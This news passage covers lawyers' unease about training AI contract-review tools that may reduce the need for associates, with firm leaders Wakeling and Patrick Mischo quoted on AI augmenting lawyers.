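The lawyers may have the most awkward objection to building the tools, which LawFuel thought could eventually make many lawyers unnecessary. An associate who teaches a tool to do the first review of a contract is helping to automate associates' work, and may not share everything they know. Wakeling told Microsoft that AI would leave lawyers "augmented, not displaced". Patrick Mischo, who runs the Luxembourg office, said that lawyers' judgement and client relationships would matter more as AI changes the work, but neither man promised that the firm would need as many associates.
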